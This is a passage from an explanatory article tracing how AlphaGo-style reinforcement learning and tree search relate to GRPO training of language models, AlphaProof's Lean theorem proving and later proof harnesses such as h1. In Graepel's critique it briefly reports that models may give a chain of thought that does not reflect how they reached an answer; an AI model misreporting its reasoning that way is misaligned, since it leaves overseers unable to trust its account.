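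This last method is closer to AlphaGo Zero's loop than GRPO is, because a stronger version of the policy supplies a target at each step. In AlphaGo Zero the extra strength came from searching ahead, whereas here it comes from giving the copy the answer, so this method needs problems that somebody has already solved.

Shi and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After one hour of training, it scored 73.8 percent on chemistry questions, compared with 48.0 for GRPO. After ten hours, the scores were 82.9 and 73.9. On the four other sets of tasks, its lead after ten hours was 0.6 to 2.3 points. Better credit assignment made learning faster in these experiments, but in most of them GRPO had nearly caught up after ten hours.

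AlphaGo's history suggests why a value function for language might be hard to train. In their 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues report that a value network trained on complete human games memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on positions from its training games and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions differ by one stone but share a result, so a game provides little more than one independent example. DeepMind solved this by playing 30 million games and training on one position from each. That is more than five times the number of answers R1-Zero generated in its entire training run, and a long chain of thought takes far more compute to produce than a quick game of Go.

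### More like one choice than a game

Researchers describe a language model's task in two ways, and *BRiTE* (2025) presents both. In the first, each token is an action, so writing an answer resembles playing a game.

In the second, the whole answer is one action. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that this makes reasoning a single-step problem with infinitely many possible actions. It resembles what researchers call a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, where the player pulls one lever, gets a payout, and the round ends.

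GRPO fits the second description better. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. If all the tokens share one advantage, adding up their updates gives the same result as a single update to the whole answer, leaving aside clipping and any adjustment for length. GRPO makes no use of the states in between, so it doesn't estimate whether the model was doing well halfway through.

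The task also lacks much of the structure of a game. In Go, an opponent replies to each move, and the player has to respond. When a model works on a mathematics problem by itself, the only new text it sees is its own. A model that runs a program has to wait for the output and respond to it, so training on long tasks with tools is somewhat more like a game, even without an opponent.

### The closer ancestor is the AlphaGo of 2016

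The first AlphaGo is a better comparison than AlphaZero. It started from human examples, as language models do, and one stage of its training was nearly the same as GRPO.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages. First, the policy learned to predict human moves from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on an online Go server. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors, and the best version predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The policy then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, in 10,000 batches of 128 games, which took a day. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network on games played by the improved policy.

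The second stage used REINFORCE, a method from 1992. For each move in a finished game, the update to the policy's weights was proportional to

(z − b) · ∇ log p(a | s)

Here *z* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *b* is a baseline, the expected result. The last part is the direction to change the weights to make move *a* more likely in position *s*. DeepMind set the baseline to zero on the first pass and used the value network on the second, which helped slightly.

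REINFORCE can be carried over from games to language by treating each token as a move and the text so far as the position. If the group's average reward is then subtracted from each reward and the result is divided by the group's standard deviation, the method becomes GRPO without the clipping and KL penalty that limit how far the model moves in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls this kind of language-model training "mathematically close to episodic REINFORCE".

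| | AlphaGo's second stage | AlphaZero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Policy trained on human moves | Random weights | Base model trained on human text |
| Attempts in training | 1.28 million games | 21 million games (Go) | About 5.3 million answers |
| Source of problems | Earlier versions of itself | Itself | A fixed set of questions |
| Search during training | No | 800 simulations per move | No |
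| What the policy learns from | Win or loss | The search's move counts | Right or wrong, plus format |
| Standard of comparison | Zero, later the value network | Not needed | Average of 16 answers |

DeepSeek experimented with tree search but didn't make it part of R1's training. The clearest difference between the first and last columns is that a fixed set of questions replaces the opponent.

In 2016, AlphaGo's policy after reinforcement learning won more than 80 percent of its games against its own earlier version, which had learned only by imitation. That match is the proper measure of what this stage achieved. Dean's figures, a rise from 11 to 85 percent of games won against the program Pachi, can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because they compare two different networks. The 85 percent is the score of AlphaGo's policy after reinforcement learning, playing without search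 against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The 11 percent is the score of an earlier network by Chris Maddison and colleagues, which had learned only from human games.

That gain is real but not enormous. By the paper's conversion, winning 79 percent of games corresponds to an advantage of about one amateur rank. Much of the program's remaining strength came from the value network and the search. Inside the search, the policy trained by imitation worked better than the one improved by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

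The nearest precedent for today's method is a stage of AlphaGo's training that clearly improved its policy but didn't make it superhuman. Today's method may achieve more, since DeepMind ran that stage for only a day and R1-Zero's gains on AIME were large. But AlphaZero's results are poor evidence for what GRPO can do, because AlphaZero's policy learned in a different way.

AlphaGo Zero's results give a rough idea of how much that difference mattered. Its final network, playing without search, scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The complete 2016 system that beat Fan Hui scored 3,144 with search. Part of the new network's strength came from a better design, so training on search results explains only some of it.

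AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, used AlphaGo Zero's training loop, including the search, but started from human games. It reached an Elo rating of 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. A language model that kept its pretraining and learned from a search at every step would resemble Master, which beat top professionals 60 games to none despite starting from human data.

### Training in 2026

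The fullest public accounts of training come from developers who release their models' weights. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists 26 reports on reasoning models from 2025, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The details of how those three companies train their models, including whether any of them uses search during training, are not public.

In the open reports, training still centers on the cycle that R1-Zero made famous. Lambert writes that such training can go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times, so the number of passes evidently varies widely. Developers still combine this training with imitation of examples and with rewards based on human preferences. Some skip reinforcement learning and train a model on the output of another model that has already had it.

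Training runs have become long. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole process for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which finished with nearly four weeks of training on 220 graphics processors. By late 2025, reports on models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash also placed more emphasis on training agents, which act over many steps and get responses from their surroundings.

Papers from 2026 mostly adjust parts of GRPO. They loosen the clipping in one direction, correct for answers written by an older version of the model, or divide the reward more finely. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) used GRPO to train a language model on Go.

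## How did AlphaProof apply AlphaZero to formal mathematics?

GRPO leaves out the search that AlphaZero used to train its policy on which moves to prefer. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that DeepMind announced in July 2024, restores that search. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model coupled with the AlphaZero algorithm. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which checks every step, and this check replaces the result of a game.

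### A proof as a game for one player

A proof in Lean starts with a goal, which is the statement to prove. The user enters a tactic, a command such as "simplify this expression" or "argue by induction", and Lean returns the goals that remain, or an error message if the tactic doesn't apply. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

In board game terms, the position is the list of open goals, with the assumptions available for each. A move is a tactic, and the player wins when no goals remain. Lean also provides the perfect simulator that AlphaZero's kind of search needs, because it computes the exact result of each tactic.

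*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) uses the small example of proving that *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k* for natural numbers *n*, *m* and *k* with *n* ≤ *m*. A proof by induction on *k* shows that the statement holds for *k* = 0, and that if it holds for *k*, it also holds for *k* + 1.

| Move | Goals still open |
|---|---|
| None yet | n + k ≤ m + k |
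| Use induction on k | (1) n + 0 ≤ m + 0; (2) n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1, assuming n + k ≤ m + k |
| Remove the zeros and use n ≤ m | (2) only |
| Add 1 to both sides of the assumption | None |

The second move splits one goal into two, and the player has to prove both. For example, induction splits the false claim that every natural number *k* equals *k* + 1 into two goals. One is to show that if *k* = *k* + 1, then *k* + 1 = *k* + 2, which follows by adding 1 to both sides. The other is to show that 0 = 1. If proving the first goal were enough, the player could prove the false claim.

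A prover needs only one tactic that works, but it has to prove every goal that tactic creates. Lample and colleagues point out that this resembles a two-player game, in which a winning move has to work against every reply. AlphaZero could save effort by concentrating on the opponent's most likely replies, but a prover can't skip any goal, because the proof would then be incomplete.

Formal mathematics is harder to search than Go in two other ways. A Go player has a limited choice of moves, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited because a tactic is text that can contain any formula. A game of Go also always ends with a result, while a search for a proof can run out of time without showing whether the statement was false or the search was too short.

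### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, designed HyperTree Proof Search to deal with these difficulties. It is the closest documented precursor of AlphaProof's search, and it repeats three steps:

1. Starting from the theorem, the search picks a promising tactic at each goal, using much the same balance as AlphaZero between the policy's preferences and the results so far. When a tactic has created several goals, the search follows all of them at once. It ends up with a set of unexplored goals that would together complete a proof.
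2. For each of these goals, the policy, a language model, writes some candidate tactics token by token. Lean runs them, and the search throws away any that fail.
3. A value function estimates how likely each new goal is to have a proof within reach. The search multiplies the values of the goals that a tactic created and passes the result back up towards the theorem.

If a tactic creates two goals with values of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the original goal gets their product, 0.45. Multiplying treats the goals as independent, which Lample and colleagues assumed for simplicity. This assumption will often be wrong, because the same missing idea can block both goals.

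AlphaProof trained while it searched for proofs. After each successful search, it extracted an efficient proof and trained the policy to write the tactics in it. The value function learned to give 1 to goals the search had proved, 0 to dead ends, and the search's own estimate to other frequently visited goals. Unlike AlphaZero's policy, which learned from every search, AlphaProof's policy learned new tactics only from searches that found a proof.

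Lample and colleagues also could not start their policy from random weights. AlphaZero could learn from random play because its moves were legal and its games produced a winner. A language model with random weights would never write a valid tactic, so it would never find a proof to learn from. They therefore trained the policy on human proofs first. For Lean, they had about 24,000 theorems containing 144,000 proof steps, far fewer steps than the number of human moves available to the first AlphaGo.

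Lample and colleagues' system improved much more on problems it could practise on. They tested it on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in formal languages. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it initially proved 38.5 percent of one part of the collection and 35.3 percent of another. It then trained on the statements in the first part, without their proofs, and its score rose to 58.6 percent on that part but only 41.0 percent on the other. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of practice, because the 58.6 percent includes every problem solved at any point during training, which allowed many more attempts.

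According to *LeanTree* (2025), HyperTree Proof Search had no open-source reproduction by mid-2025, and only its original research group had built on it. *LeanTree* attributes this mainly to a shortage of tools and suitable data.

### A million problems in Lean

Mathematicians have written few formal proofs because the work is slow. Lample and colleagues mention the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, which took more than 20 person-years. Problems in ordinary language are plentiful, so DeepMind turned to autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical statements into a formal language. Its researchers trained a version of Gemini to do this and used it to translate around a million problems into Lean.

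A Nature Asia press release (2025) gives a figure of 80 million formal statements. The figure of a million refers to problems before translation, so the two are compatible if the translator produced many versions of each problem.

People chose these problems, but AlphaProof received them without solutions and had to find the proofs itself. This let it train despite the shortage of formal proofs to imitate.

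Some of the translations were wrong. *alphaproof and the imo*, an independent analysis based on DeepMind's announcement and a talk by AlphaProof researcher Thomas Hubert, explains that this did little harm in training because the system just needed many statements to work on. If the translator leaves out the word "positive" from a problem about positive whole numbers, the new statement may be false, but AlphaProof can look for a disproof and learn from that. Translation errors matter much more when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

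AlphaProof's main training went like this:

1. A pretrained network learned to imitate human proofs. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes this stage as training on pairs, each consisting of a position and the next tactic, from formal libraries such as Mathlib, Lean's main collection of mathematics.
2. Given a translated problem, a tree search looked for a proof or a disproof.
3. Lean checked what the search found, and training reinforced the network with each verified proof.
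4. The improved network guided later searches, which could solve harder problems.

DeepMind ran this loop on millions of problems for several weeks before the olympiad.

When a goal splits into several, AlphaProof's tree search first works on the one that looks hardest, whereas HyperTree Proof Search follows all of them at once. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives the reason that a proof takes as long as its longest branch. Proving the easier goals first would also be wasted effort if the hardest one turned out to be impossible to prove.

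*AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, adds that when a tactic splits a goal into several, the search passes back the value of the hardest one. If a tactic creates ten goals, each with a value of 0.9, this rule gives 0.9, whereas multiplying the values gives about 0.35. A system that multiplies will therefore tend to avoid tactics that create many small goals. AlphaProof's rule penalizes them less, which may have suited it to long proofs with many cases.

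### Training on variations of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variants of the problem, tried to prove or disprove them, and learned from its successes until it could solve the original. *alphaproof and the imo* notes that these changes to the network applied only to that problem. The abstract of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system, says AlphaProof can learn from millions of variants in this way.

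Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind gave examples of variants in a podcast interview, which Rute (2024) summarised for a forum of Lean users in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*. A variant might restrict the statement to even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Many variants are easier than the original, which matters because the network has no successes to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails. GRPO has the same difficulty when all the answers in a group are wrong.

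Rute also explained why this might work better than searching for longer. If a language model writes a thousand separate proofs, the last attempt gains nothing from the first 999. A tree search repeats less work because attempts that begin the same way share their opening steps, but it can still reach similar goals on two branches and have to work on each from scratch. Storing finished goals helps only if exactly the same goal comes up again. Training can carry over what the system has learned to similar goals and to other searches running at the same time.

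Rute suspected that this was the main advance in AlphaProof. DeepMind hadn't yet published its methods, but Kohli had said that earlier approaches couldn't have solved these problems even with months of computing, and *alphaproof and the imo* reports that Hubert also suggested this stage was crucial. The miniF2F results support Rute's suspicion, since practice on the target problems helped far more than practice on others.

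AlphaZero had no such component, because its training ended before a match began. *DeepMind’s latest*, an Ars Technica article from November 2025, says that no other system had one either. This is slightly overstated, since Rute knew of one earlier system, TacticZero, that used reinforcement learning to prove a single theorem.

### The 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points and solved the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved.

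Two former gold medallists, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the solutions by the contest's rules, but the systems did not work under the same conditions as the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, which was sometimes difficult. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, DeepMind's team needed more than a day to express one of the combinatorics problems, about a snail trying to cross a board with hidden monsters.

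The systems also had far more time than students, who get nine hours for all six problems. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) quotes Gowers as saying that human contestants would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time, but he added that the result was well beyond what automatic theorem provers could do before.

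AlphaProof also had help finding answers. Lean can check a proof that a number is the right answer, but some problems ask the contestant to find that number first. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a forum thread where members of the AlphaProof team answered questions, Wieser (2024) confirmed that the team had given the system statements with the answer left blank. A participant in a later thread, Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), quotes the explanation in DeepMind's paper. The public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which could also run Python programs, suggested hundreds of possible answers to each such problem, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them.

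AlphaProof had the right answer to the snail problem on its list but did not find a proof. According to the later discussion, Gemini had suggested the correct answer to every problem that needed one. This rules out the possibility, raised in *alphaproof and the imo*, that AlphaProof failed because the right answer was not on its list.

These conditions make the comparison with a silver medallist rather loose. They matter less for the comparison with AlphaZero, because AlphaProof still had to find three difficult proofs, and Lean could check them without human judgement.

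AlphaProof's proofs looked strange. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers (*a*, *b*) for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* eventually stops changing as *n* grows. The only such pair is (1, 1). AlphaProof found the main idea of a good human solution, looking at remainders after division by *ab* + 1. But in Wieser's 2024 thread, the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed that its proof began with a pointless induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2.

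Kevin Lacker, another participant, compared the useless steps in AlphaProof's proofs to the apparently random moves AlphaGo would make once it was winning. Both systems learned from a reward for success, with no reward for elegance. AlphaGo received the same reward for winning by one point as for winning by twenty, and a proof with useless steps is still valid.

AlphaProof's solution to the hardest problem was less like what a person would write. The problem asks about functions that satisfy one of two equations for every pair of rational numbers. Human solvers usually begin by proving general facts about such functions. According to *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof instead applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. The analysis considers this about as unsophisticated as a solution could be and finds no sign of what mathematicians would call creativity.

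Gowers was more impressed, at least by one non-obvious construction the program found, which he called well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. Both opinions rest on three proofs, so they don't settle whether AlphaProof had anything like AlphaGo's move 37. But one might expect a proof made of a long list of cases from a system that can search for days and doesn't favor short explanations.

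### How much of this was AlphaZero?

| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| What decides success | The rules of the game | Lean |
| Tree search during training | Yes | Yes |
| Starting point | Random weights | A pretrained model that had also learned from human Lean proofs |
| Source of problems | An opponent, itself | People, through machine translation, plus its own variants |
| Training on the task in hand | No | Yes, for the hardest problems |
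| Range | One game for each network | Mathematics that someone can state in Lean |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that AlphaProof revived part of the game-playing program. Its reward was about as reliable as the result of a Go game, and its network improved by learning from searches it had guided.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof had no opponent. Scientific American writes that AlphaProof "repeatedly competes against itself", and Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, described the system in Wieser's thread as "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean". Both use the idea of self-play loosely. Lean accepts or rejects a tactic, but it never chooses a reply to make the problem harder for AlphaProof, and it doesn't get stronger as AlphaProof does. AlphaProof's problems came mostly from people, and its variants stayed close to a problem a person had written.

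Andy Jiang, another participant in the thread, imagined a system closer to AlphaZero that would be given only Lean and its library and told to prove theorems. AlphaProof instead learned from a large collection of problems similar to those in the contest. *alphaproof and the imo* discusses the related idea of generating Lean statements at random, but suggests that most would probably be trivial.

AlphaProof is closer to AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and then used AlphaGo Zero's training loop, than to AlphaZero. But Master's policy learned from the search's move probabilities at every turn, while Google DeepMind emphasises that AlphaProof learns from finished, verified proofs, as HyperTree Proof Search did.

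### AlphaProof as a tool

When DeepMind announced the olympiad result, people in Wieser's thread disagreed about whether such a system would be useful in research. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard doubted it. He argued that olympiad problems need only a small, well-known set of techniques, and that Lean could not yet express even the statements of the interesting conjectures in his field.

Morrison thought useful applications were much closer. Mathematicians working on a large problem often come across a smaller statement that looks true and would help if it were. Morrison imagined giving that statement to an "inhuman weird self-trained incomprehensible AI" and sometimes getting back "Yes". Even if the proof were unreadable, the mathematician would know that the idea was worth pursuing.

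Other developers adopted parts of AlphaProof's approach. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls AlphaProof the pioneer among reinforcement-learning agents for Lean and describes several later systems. Harmonic's Aristotle is one of the closest to AlphaProof in method. It combines a model trained for proof search with Monte Carlo tree search, but also reasons in ordinary language. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. DeepMind's own gold-medal system that year was a version of Gemini that worked in ordinary language, without Lean.

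By 2026, AlphaProof was doing roughly the job Morrison had described, except that the requests came from language models. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, explains how this works in AlphaProof Nexus, a group of DeepMind agents built on Gemini. An agent sketches a proof in Lean and writes "sorry", a placeholder that Lean accepts, in place of the parts it can't yet prove. It can then send one of these gaps to AlphaProof, which searches for a proof of that goal alone. The system stores the result so that other agents don't have to repeat the request. The proof is finished when no placeholders remain and a separate program has checked it.

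At the 2024 olympiad, Gemini suggested possible answers and AlphaProof did all the proving. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini instead plans the proof and decides when to call AlphaProof, which fills in some of the steps.

DeepMind has since also used the name for AlphaProof Code, a system that checks software. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs verify the app's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions.

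## Is tree search still needed once language models reason at length?

AlphaProof brought AlphaZero's search to mathematics in 2024, but by 2026 it was filling in steps of proofs that language models had planned. By then, those models could work on a problem for hours without tree search. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main authors, argued in MIT Technology Review in autumn 2026 that they still lack what made AlphaGo work. The title of his essay is a warning not to be fooled into thinking that LLMs reason.

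### Graepel's case against the chain of thought

Graepel credits AlphaGo's move 37 to search, and he considers the common description of it as a flash of machine intuition the biggest misunderstanding about AlphaGo. According to 机器之心's account of his essay, he treats the policy network as the intuitive part of the system, and it rated the move as very unlikely. Only the search, with its tree of thousands of branches, found that the move led to a better outcome. ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a short Japanese introduction to the essay, likewise says that the move came from comparing possible futures.

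Graepel borrows Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. AlphaGo needed both. Deep Blue could manage in chess by using human-written rules to evaluate 200 million positions a second, looking six to eight moves ahead. In Go, a stone's value may depend on what happens dozens of turns later, so a search without trained intuition would fail to find good moves. But AlphaGo would have passed over move 37 if it had relied on intuition alone.

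In these terms, a language model is an extremely well-trained System 1. Graepel accepts that a chain of thought makes it better, especially at mathematics and programming. But every intermediate step comes from the same next-token prediction, run for longer before the answer, and no separate mechanism can override that prediction the way AlphaGo's search overrode its policy. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, praised the essay and said that real reasoning has to involve search.

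Graepel makes three charges against chatbots:

1. They keep no explicit record of what they currently believe. Nobody can look up which hypotheses a model is considering, how confident it is in each, or which questions it has left open.
2. They don't separate what they know from how they use it, because both are tangled up in the weights of one network.
3. Their chains of thought look like deliberation, but models often make up such explanations afterwards. A model may reach its answer by one route and report another.

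David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, replied that all three charges apply to people too, and asked whether he would count as able to reason. Graepel answered that Duvenaud doesn't reason well on his own either, but does much better with pen and paper, and better still when he strictly follows the scientific method, because a structured process protects people from their biases. Duvenaud then pointed out that, by this definition, giving language models similar tools should make them able to reason, and asked whether Graepel planned to do that.

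Graepel left DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and co-founded Metis Reasoning, a London company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Metis Reasoning* that the company plans AI that writes down its beliefs and its confidence in each, so that people can audit them. Another component would decide whether the evidence was good enough to add a belief, and the system would take whichever next step reduced uncertainty most. Graepel would still use language models to suggest approaches, operate tools and help weigh evidence. The company's white paper opens with move 37 and says that language models have some problems that no amount of scaling can solve, so Graepel has a commercial interest in the argument.

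His charges are mainly about whether people can check how a system reached its conclusion. That matters a great deal in medicine or engineering, where someone has to find out what caused a mistake, but a system can be hard to inspect and still get the right answer. AlphaGo is also open to the second charge. Anyone could read its search tree, but a neural network estimated the value of each position, and nobody could inspect that network to find out why it rated Black ahead.

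Another critic told Graepel that his question hardly mattered, given how much language models can already do. Graepel asked whether the models were reliable where nobody could verify the answer, whether they had produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the critic would let one choose a medical treatment. The critic conceded "not yet," but blamed current reinforcement learning methods and expected the problem to go away. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the question of whether AI can reason as far from settled. It is easier to test whether a system needs tree search to solve hard problems.

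### Search in the program and search in the text

A chain of thought can correct a model's first guess even though, as Graepel points out, the same process produces both the chain and the answer after it. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. If it has to answer at once, it may well favor a wrong number, such as 418. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, those results become part of the text it continues from, and 408 becomes by far the most likely answer without any change to the model's weights.

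AlphaGo's search relied on neural networks for judgment, calling them thousands of times on different positions. The program added an exact simulation of the game and a rule for deciding which branch to explore next. A reasoning model can also do a kind of search by trying an approach, finding a contradiction, and going back to try another, but it has to do the judging, simulating and choosing itself, in text.

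| | AlphaGo's tree search | A chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| What chooses the next thing to try | DeepMind's formula, using the policy | The model |
| What works out the result of a step | The rules of Go | The model |
| What judges an unfinished attempt | The value network and simulated games | The model |
| Where the record of earlier attempts is | The tree | The text so far |

A chain of thought is weakest in the second row. AlphaGo's simulator always computed the next board position correctly, whereas a model can make an algebra mistake and build on it for pages. The model has an advantage in the first row because it isn't tied to one formula. It can do things that aren't moves in a search tree, such as noticing that three failed approaches share a flaw and dropping them all, or restating the problem.

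It is less clear how well models use this freedom. In 2026, researchers extracted search trees from the reasoning traces of language models and found that the planning was shallow. This supports Graepel, since a model that seldom looks far ahead isn't doing what AlphaGo did before move 37. But if his third charge is right and a chain of thought is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer, a tree extracted from it may leave out planning that the model did without writing it down.

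### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried giving a language model the kind of search AlphaGo used. It lists the attempt in its R1 report among the approaches that didn't work.

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search in a training loop close to AlphaGo Zero's. A search tree needs points where it can branch, so DeepSeek prompted its model to mark off the steps of an answer. It then used the search to look for answers to a collection of questions, guided by a value model it had already trained. DeepSeek trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, and planned to repeat the cycle.

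One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. With 250 choices at each move, ten moves of Go allow about 10²⁴ sequences. With 100,000 possible tokens, ten tokens of text allow 10⁵⁰, and ten tokens may be less than a sentence. Most are nonsense that the policy would never write, but a great many are sensible. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try from each point, but the model then tended to get stuck in local optima, approaches that looked better than the nearby alternatives but weren't the best available.

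The value model was the other obstacle. It guided every step of the search, so its errors led directly to worse answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge unfinished reasoning. AlphaGo's developers got around a similar difficulty by having the program play 30 million quick games. An unfinished proof in English has no equivalent of a board position, and a reader may not be able to tell whether it is nearly complete or hopeless.

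DeepSeek did find that tree search could improve a model's answers if a trained value model was already in place, but it couldn't get repeated improvement through training to work. This is one company's experience with the models of early 2025, and a later attempt might succeed. Both obstacles come from searching through ordinary language. They should be smaller in Lean, where every step has an exact result and the remaining goals are always listed, so Lean should be the most likely place in mathematics for tree search to justify the extra computation.

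### Specialized provers and a plain loop

Developers of formal provers have mostly built on that expectation. Because Lean can check intermediate steps, a program can break a theorem into lemmas, give each one to a separate agent and combine the results. The full AlphaProof Nexus system has this division of work written into its code, and its agents can call on AlphaProof's tree search to close gaps in a proof. DeepMind also described a basic version, in which one agent works in a loop with Lean, so the elaborate system can be compared with a simple one. Many other systems were introduced together with a stronger model or a larger budget, which made it hard to tell what the added structure contributed.

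Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, set out to measure this directly. They worked at Meta and published their results at the end of October. Their program, also called h1, builds on the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus and on other simple loops. It is a harness around a language model and has no search tree, no value function and no prescribed plan:

1. The model edits a file containing the Lean statement. After every edit, Lean compiles the file and returns any errors, along with the goals that are still open. The model can also search Lean's library, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof, and it chooses when to do so.
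2. When the model submits the file or reaches a limit on the number of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. It rejects placeholders and added assumptions.
3. If the proof fails, a language model condenses everything so far into a summary of what has been proved, what went wrong and which lemmas were useful. It also discourages giving up. The model then carries on from the same file with this summary in front of it.

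The loop continues until the proof passes or the money runs out. Successful attempts took up to 1,123 rounds of summarizing and 95 hours of work, and produced proofs of up to 7,124 lines.

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five open problems from Paul Erdős's collection, using the same language model for both. A single attempt by h1 did better than three attempts by Nexus's basic agent, at a lower average cost per success. h1 also achieved a better trade-off between problems solved and money spent than the full Nexus system. Five problems is a small sample, and the comparison doesn't isolate tree search, since the full system has other parts that h1 lacks. Still, the full system had no advantage over h1 on these research problems, even though only the full system could use AlphaProof's search.

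They also compared h1 with several other systems:

| Test | h1 | Specialized system | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 problems from a US undergraduate contest | 598 solved, about $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, about $1.47 per problem | Yes |
| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | 50 solved with a cap below about $0.30 per problem | AlphaProof: 50 solved | No |
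| The same 100 conjectures | 66 solved with a cap of $25 per problem | A DeepMind prover agent: 66 solved with a cap of $100 | Probably |
| Hardest problem of the 2025 contest | Solved for $81.52 | Numina: solved with a budget of $1,000 | No |

Goedel-Architect plans a set of interdependent lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. Its best result, 597 problems solved, allowed four attempts per problem and started from proofs in ordinary language. The one-problem difference between the two systems is too small to matter, but h1 reached its result with one attempt per problem and at lower cost.

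The result against AlphaProof is striking because it cost so little. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is cheap and has open weights, and a cap of $0.30 per problem limits the cost of the whole set of 100 to $30. With a cap of $4.89 per problem, it solved 64. But this is poor evidence about search, because DeepSeek V4 Flash is newer than the model in AlphaProof and may have read solutions to some of these problems in pretraining, since people had already published them in ordinary language. The comparison shows that AlphaProof is no longer needed to get its results on such problems, but not how well its search would do with a 2026 model as its policy.

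Testing on open problems avoids the worry that solutions have already been published. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 236 statements listed as open, and it settled eight. One was whether a particular highly entangled state of nine ten-level quantum systems exists. It also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in Lean, in one run each. None of these results required a program to choose which branch of a proof the model should explore.

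### What the plain loop keeps

A simple harness wasn't enough by itself. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 when both ran in AxProverBase, another simple loop. In h1, with the same budget, Gemini 3 Flash came out ahead, mainly because h1 lets the model change a few lines instead of rewriting a whole proof and reuses text the model has already processed. New output can cost up to 100 times as much as this stored input, so a wasteful loop uses up its budget long before the model runs out of approaches to try.

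Weak baselines can make elaborate systems look necessary. Goedel-Architect compared its system with a simpler method that solved 54.5 percent of a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems, given 32 attempts at each. With the same model, h1 solved 89 percent of the full benchmark, given one attempt at each problem.

One long attempt can also be a better use of money than many short ones. On the five Erdős problems, extending a run of h1 could cost less than starting again, probably because separate attempts don't use one another's results. Jason Rute gave the same reason for AlphaProof's training on variants. AlphaProof retained what it learned by changing the network's weights, whereas h1 uses a written summary and a half-finished file. Starting afresh still helped on some problems that a single run had failed to solve, perhaps because a summary can preserve a mistaken idea.

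Moalla and colleagues present their findings as an example of the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. The argument can be used against search here, even though Sutton names search as one of the two methods that keep improving with computation, because h1 still uses plenty of computation and tries many approaches without a human deciding how to organize them.

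The results also give Graepel some support. h1 has a file that records what the model has proved, a list of open goals and an independent judge that accepts nothing without evidence. These are roughly what he says a chatbot lacks, and they correspond to the pen and paper in his reply to Duvenaud. The model's knowledge is still tangled up in its weights, and it may still invent its explanations, but this does little harm in Lean, which can check the proof without them. His argument is stronger for medicine, where no program can certify a diagnosis line by line.

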